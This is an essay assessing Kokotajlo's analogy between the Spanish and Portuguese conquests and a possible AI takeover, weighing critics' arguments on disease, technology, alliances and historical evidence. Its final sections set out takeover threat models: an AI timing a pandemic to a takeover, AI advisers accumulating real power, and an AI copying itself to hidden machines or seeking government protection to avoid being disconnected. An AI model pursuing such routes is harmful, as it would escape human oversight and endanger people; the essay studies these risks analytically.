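In his later review, Kokotajlo said he had since read three books by historians and that the post had held up very well. He called the criticism about disease "pretty wrong". The review does not name the books, so his statement is mainly evidence of his opinion. But the evidence from Mexico largely supports him on disease, because smallpox struck both sides and Tlaxcala had joined the Spaniards before it arrived. The evidence is weaker for his claim that the Spaniards won through a moderate lead in technology and experience.

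### Conquest without an epidemic

Afonso de Albuquerque matters to the argument because no virgin-soil epidemic helped him. Kokotajlo had not heard of him before starting the post, but guessed that Cortés and Pizarro would have a contemporary with a similar record, and found Afonso after about twenty minutes of searching. This shows that the two Spaniards were not unique, but someone who searches for successful conquerors will not learn how many others failed.

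Afonso planned to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean and stop Portugal's competitors from trading there. Kokotajlo writes that he completed the plan by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Afonso had more reinforcements and support from home than Cortés or Pizarro, although Kokotajlo notes that, like them, he usually fought larger armies. But Afonso failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513, so the plan was not fully completed. He also lost Goa within months of first taking it in 1510 and had to retake it.

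Barnett objected that Portugal took ports but not whole civilisations, which is the pattern one would expect if disease had made the difference in the Americas. Kokotajlo answered that Portugal took ports because its advantage was mainly in ships. One commenter added that the monsoon winds reversed every six months, which made trading voyages highly predictable. Commanders of a fleet who knew when and where merchants would sail could control a great deal of trade without ruling much land.

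Barnett's objection is mostly right. The best counterexample to Barnett's description is Afonso's capture in 1511 of Malacca, the capital of a sultanate that ruled much of the Malay Peninsula. But the sultan escaped, and his family continued to rule nearby territory while the Portuguese held the city, so Afonso had taken the state's richest port without gaining control of the rest of the state.

The British takeover of Bengal, which another commenter suggested, fits Kokotajlo's account of conquest better. In 1757 Robert Clive of the East India Company, a British trading firm, won the battle of Plassey with about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against an army of perhaps 50,000. He had secretly arranged for Mir Jafar, an opposing commander, to change sides, and much of that army never fought. This betrayal contributed at least as much as technology to the victory. Eight years later the Company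 gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Barnett had objected that Europeans conquered India only centuries after Afonso, with a large technological lead and vast fleets. Kokotajlo replied that the fleets resulted from earlier conquests and that the technological lead at Plassey was probably smaller than Cortés's.

A reader of Lakeman's essay suggested comparing the Moroccan invasion of the Songhai empire in West Africa. In 1591 about 4,000 Moroccan troops crossed the Sahara and defeated a much larger army with firearms. This counts against Barnett's use of Africa, because a small force brought down an African empire without introducing a new disease. But the case is better evidence that a small force can destroy a government than that it can replace one, because the Moroccans could not suppress the revolts that followed.

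### How large was the Spanish lead?

Kokotajlo's argument depends on the Spanish technological advantage having been moderate. If it was enormous, the conquests are compatible with the view that an AI would need overwhelming technology. To show that equipment was not enough, he argued that if Cortés had given his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they would probably not have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country better than Cortés did. This is plausible, but it shows only that the Spaniards also needed skill or experience. Their technological lead could still have been very large.

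One commenter quoted a military historian who described Native American military technology as "thousands of years behind" that of Old World farming societies. Lakeman also thinks the gap was decisive, and ranks cavalry as the biggest advantage, followed by iron armour and weapons. On flat ground, the Inca tried to stop horsemen with barricades, missiles and superior numbers, and almost always failed. They later learned to attack horses on slopes, where the animals slowed down or stumbled.

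At Kokotajlo's talk, Daniel Filan asked whether armour that native weapons could not pierce was a kind of god-like power, because its wearer could hurt others without being hurt. Kokotajlo replied that many Spaniards had swapped their metal armour for Aztec cotton armour, that plenty of them died in battle, and that they were nearly wiped out several times. Their defeat in Tenochtitlan in June 1520 supports him. The Spanish lead seems to have been very large on open ground but much smaller in city streets, on causeways and in mountain passes. "Moderate" is therefore a doubtful description of that lead, although it was far from the invincibility Kokotajlo was arguing against.

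Lakeman puts more weight on leadership than on luck. He guesses that if each conquest were rerun 1,000 times, Cortés and Pizarro would each succeed about 500 times and an average commander perhaps 100 times, though he admits he made these numbers up. If the two conquests were independent, both would succeed a quarter of the time under the real leaders and 1 percent of the time under average ones. But Pizarro had learned from Cortés, so the chance of both succeeding was probably higher.

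He supports the guess with a list of failures, including the Spanish expeditions that Hernando de Soto and Francisco Vázquez de Coronado led into North America. But most of the failed expeditions never found an empire to seize, so they are evidence that exploring was dangerous and say little about the odds of success against a large state. Pedro de Alvarado's failure in the northern Andes, which Dyck describes, is also weak evidence about those odds, because after a disastrous crossing of the mountains he found that Pizarro's partner, Diego de Almagro, had got there first.

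Lakeman's *Conquest of the Incas* relies mainly on Kim MacQuarrie's popular history of the Incas and, for Mexico, on the conquistador Bernal Díaz. This affects its account of Cajamarca, where the Spaniards ambushed Atahualpa's attendants, most of them unarmed, and the main Inca army never fought. Lakeman asks how 168 men could defeat an army of 30,000 to 80,000, and sets aside the claim that Atahualpa's followers were unarmed because MacQuarrie doesn't say so. We can learn from Atahualpa's capture what surprise and a hostage can achieve, but little about how such a small force would do in open battle.

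### How far the Spaniards ruled

Many historians now reject the question of how a small group of Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires. Dyck calls it misleading because the fighting involved shifting alliances in which each group had its own aims. Stefan Rinke, one of the historians Dyck reviews, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger Mesoamerican war. In Guatemala the Kaqchikel, a Maya people, first helped the Spaniards and then rose against them twice.

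Restall adds that the conquest was incomplete throughout the sixteenth century. J. C. Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* (2019) extends the criticism to European expansion, arguing that before the nineteenth century Europeans had no decisive military advantage over the major powers of Asia and Africa and often deferred to them. *Re-Visualizing History* (2026) describes Spanish centres of power in Peru surrounded by a vast Andean territory outside their control. It also finds that colonial writers concealed how much the conquest depended on Andean allies and diplomacy.

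Together, these histories are the strongest recent case against treating the conquests as examples of a few hundred men defeating millions, though none of them is about AI. They weaken Kokotajlo's account of takeover less, because he had already described conquest as a process of winning allies. He also replied that complete control is the wrong standard, because a people has been conquered once it has no realistic chance of expelling the invaders, even if direct rule takes another century. Likewise, people could lose the ability to stop AI long before it controlled everything.

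This standard is reasonable, but it implies that the conquest of Peru took longer than the story of Cajamarca suggests. The Inca still had a realistic chance of driving the Spaniards out in 1536, more than three years after Atahualpa's capture, and lost it only when Manco Inca's attacks on Cuzco and Lima failed.

The Spaniards fought one another throughout the conquests, and the alliances also don't explain why no local ruler exploited these divisions and ended up in charge. Kokotajlo raised this puzzle himself, and Lakeman asks how Cortés could have come to rule Mexico if his allies were really manipulating him.

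The population loss after the conquest may be part of the answer. In 1521 Cortés's allies could probably have overwhelmed his 900 Spaniards if they had united. Over the rest of the century, epidemics killed a large share of the allies and their descendants while settlers kept arriving from Spain. Even if power fell only in proportion to population, these changes would have made Spanish rule much harder to overthrow. Barnett may therefore be right that disease was essential to Spanish control of Mexico, even if it was not essential to Cortés's victory. Kokotajlo had predicted that he would find evidence that disease helped the Spaniards keep control, but histories focused on the conquest were a poor place to look for it.

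### A pandemic as the cause of disorder

Barnett thought the main lesson for AI was that pandemics can kill large numbers of people, so researchers should consider whether an AI might use one against humanity. Kokotajlo agreed that possible causes of disorder were worth thinking about, and said an AI might arrange a pandemic for about the time it tried to take over.

The historical cases only partly support this concern. Most European governments survived the Black Death, but an epidemic was more dangerous when an immune outsider could exploit it, as the Spaniards did in Mexico. An AI can't catch a disease, so it would have the same advantage. If half of humanity died and human power fell in proportion, the AI's power relative to humanity's would double.

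But an AI depends on electricity, computer chips and repairs, which today require many workers. The Spaniards could live on maize that the survivors grew, whereas an AI could lose its power supply if industry collapsed. Barnett's lesson therefore applies most strongly to an AI that no longer needs human workers.

### Where an AI would differ from the conquistadors

Cortés found allies who already had rulers, armies and grievances against the Aztecs, much as an AI would find companies, governments and political movements that want an advantage over their rivals. Kokotajlo suggested that a conflict might set people with AI advisers against people without them, and that the advisers might hold the real power by the end. People might be more suspicious of an AI than the Tlaxcalans were of Cortés, but if they thought of it as a tool, they might not see it as a possible ruler.

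The Spaniards' reinforcements came from across an ocean that their enemies could not cross. Both expeditions began with a few hundred men and eventually had more than a thousand. An AI could multiply much faster by copying itself, but each copy would need a computer, and people can enter the buildings where those computers are kept and disconnect them. An AI could remove this weakness by spreading to machines its opponents can't find or by gaining a government's protection.

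Speed could help either an AI or the people resisting it. Cortés took more than two years to capture Tenochtitlan, and the Inca had time to discover how to fight cavalry. A fast AI might leave people no time to learn from their first mistakes. However, governments can now warn one another within minutes, while the Inca had heard nothing about the conquest of Mexico when Pizarro arrived.

Experience may be the most uncertain difference. Kokotajlo thought the Spaniards had the advantage because they had already met and conquered other peoples. No AI has taken over a world before, but he argued that superior intelligence might make up for that. An AI could also learn about human politics from centuries of written history, whereas people have no earlier AI takeover to study. They can still prepare for one. A comment under the post gives the example of Japan, which modernised in time to keep its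 independence despite a large technological gap with the West in the 1850s. Its leaders had followed China's defeat by Britain in the Opium War a decade earlier and knew what might happen to them.
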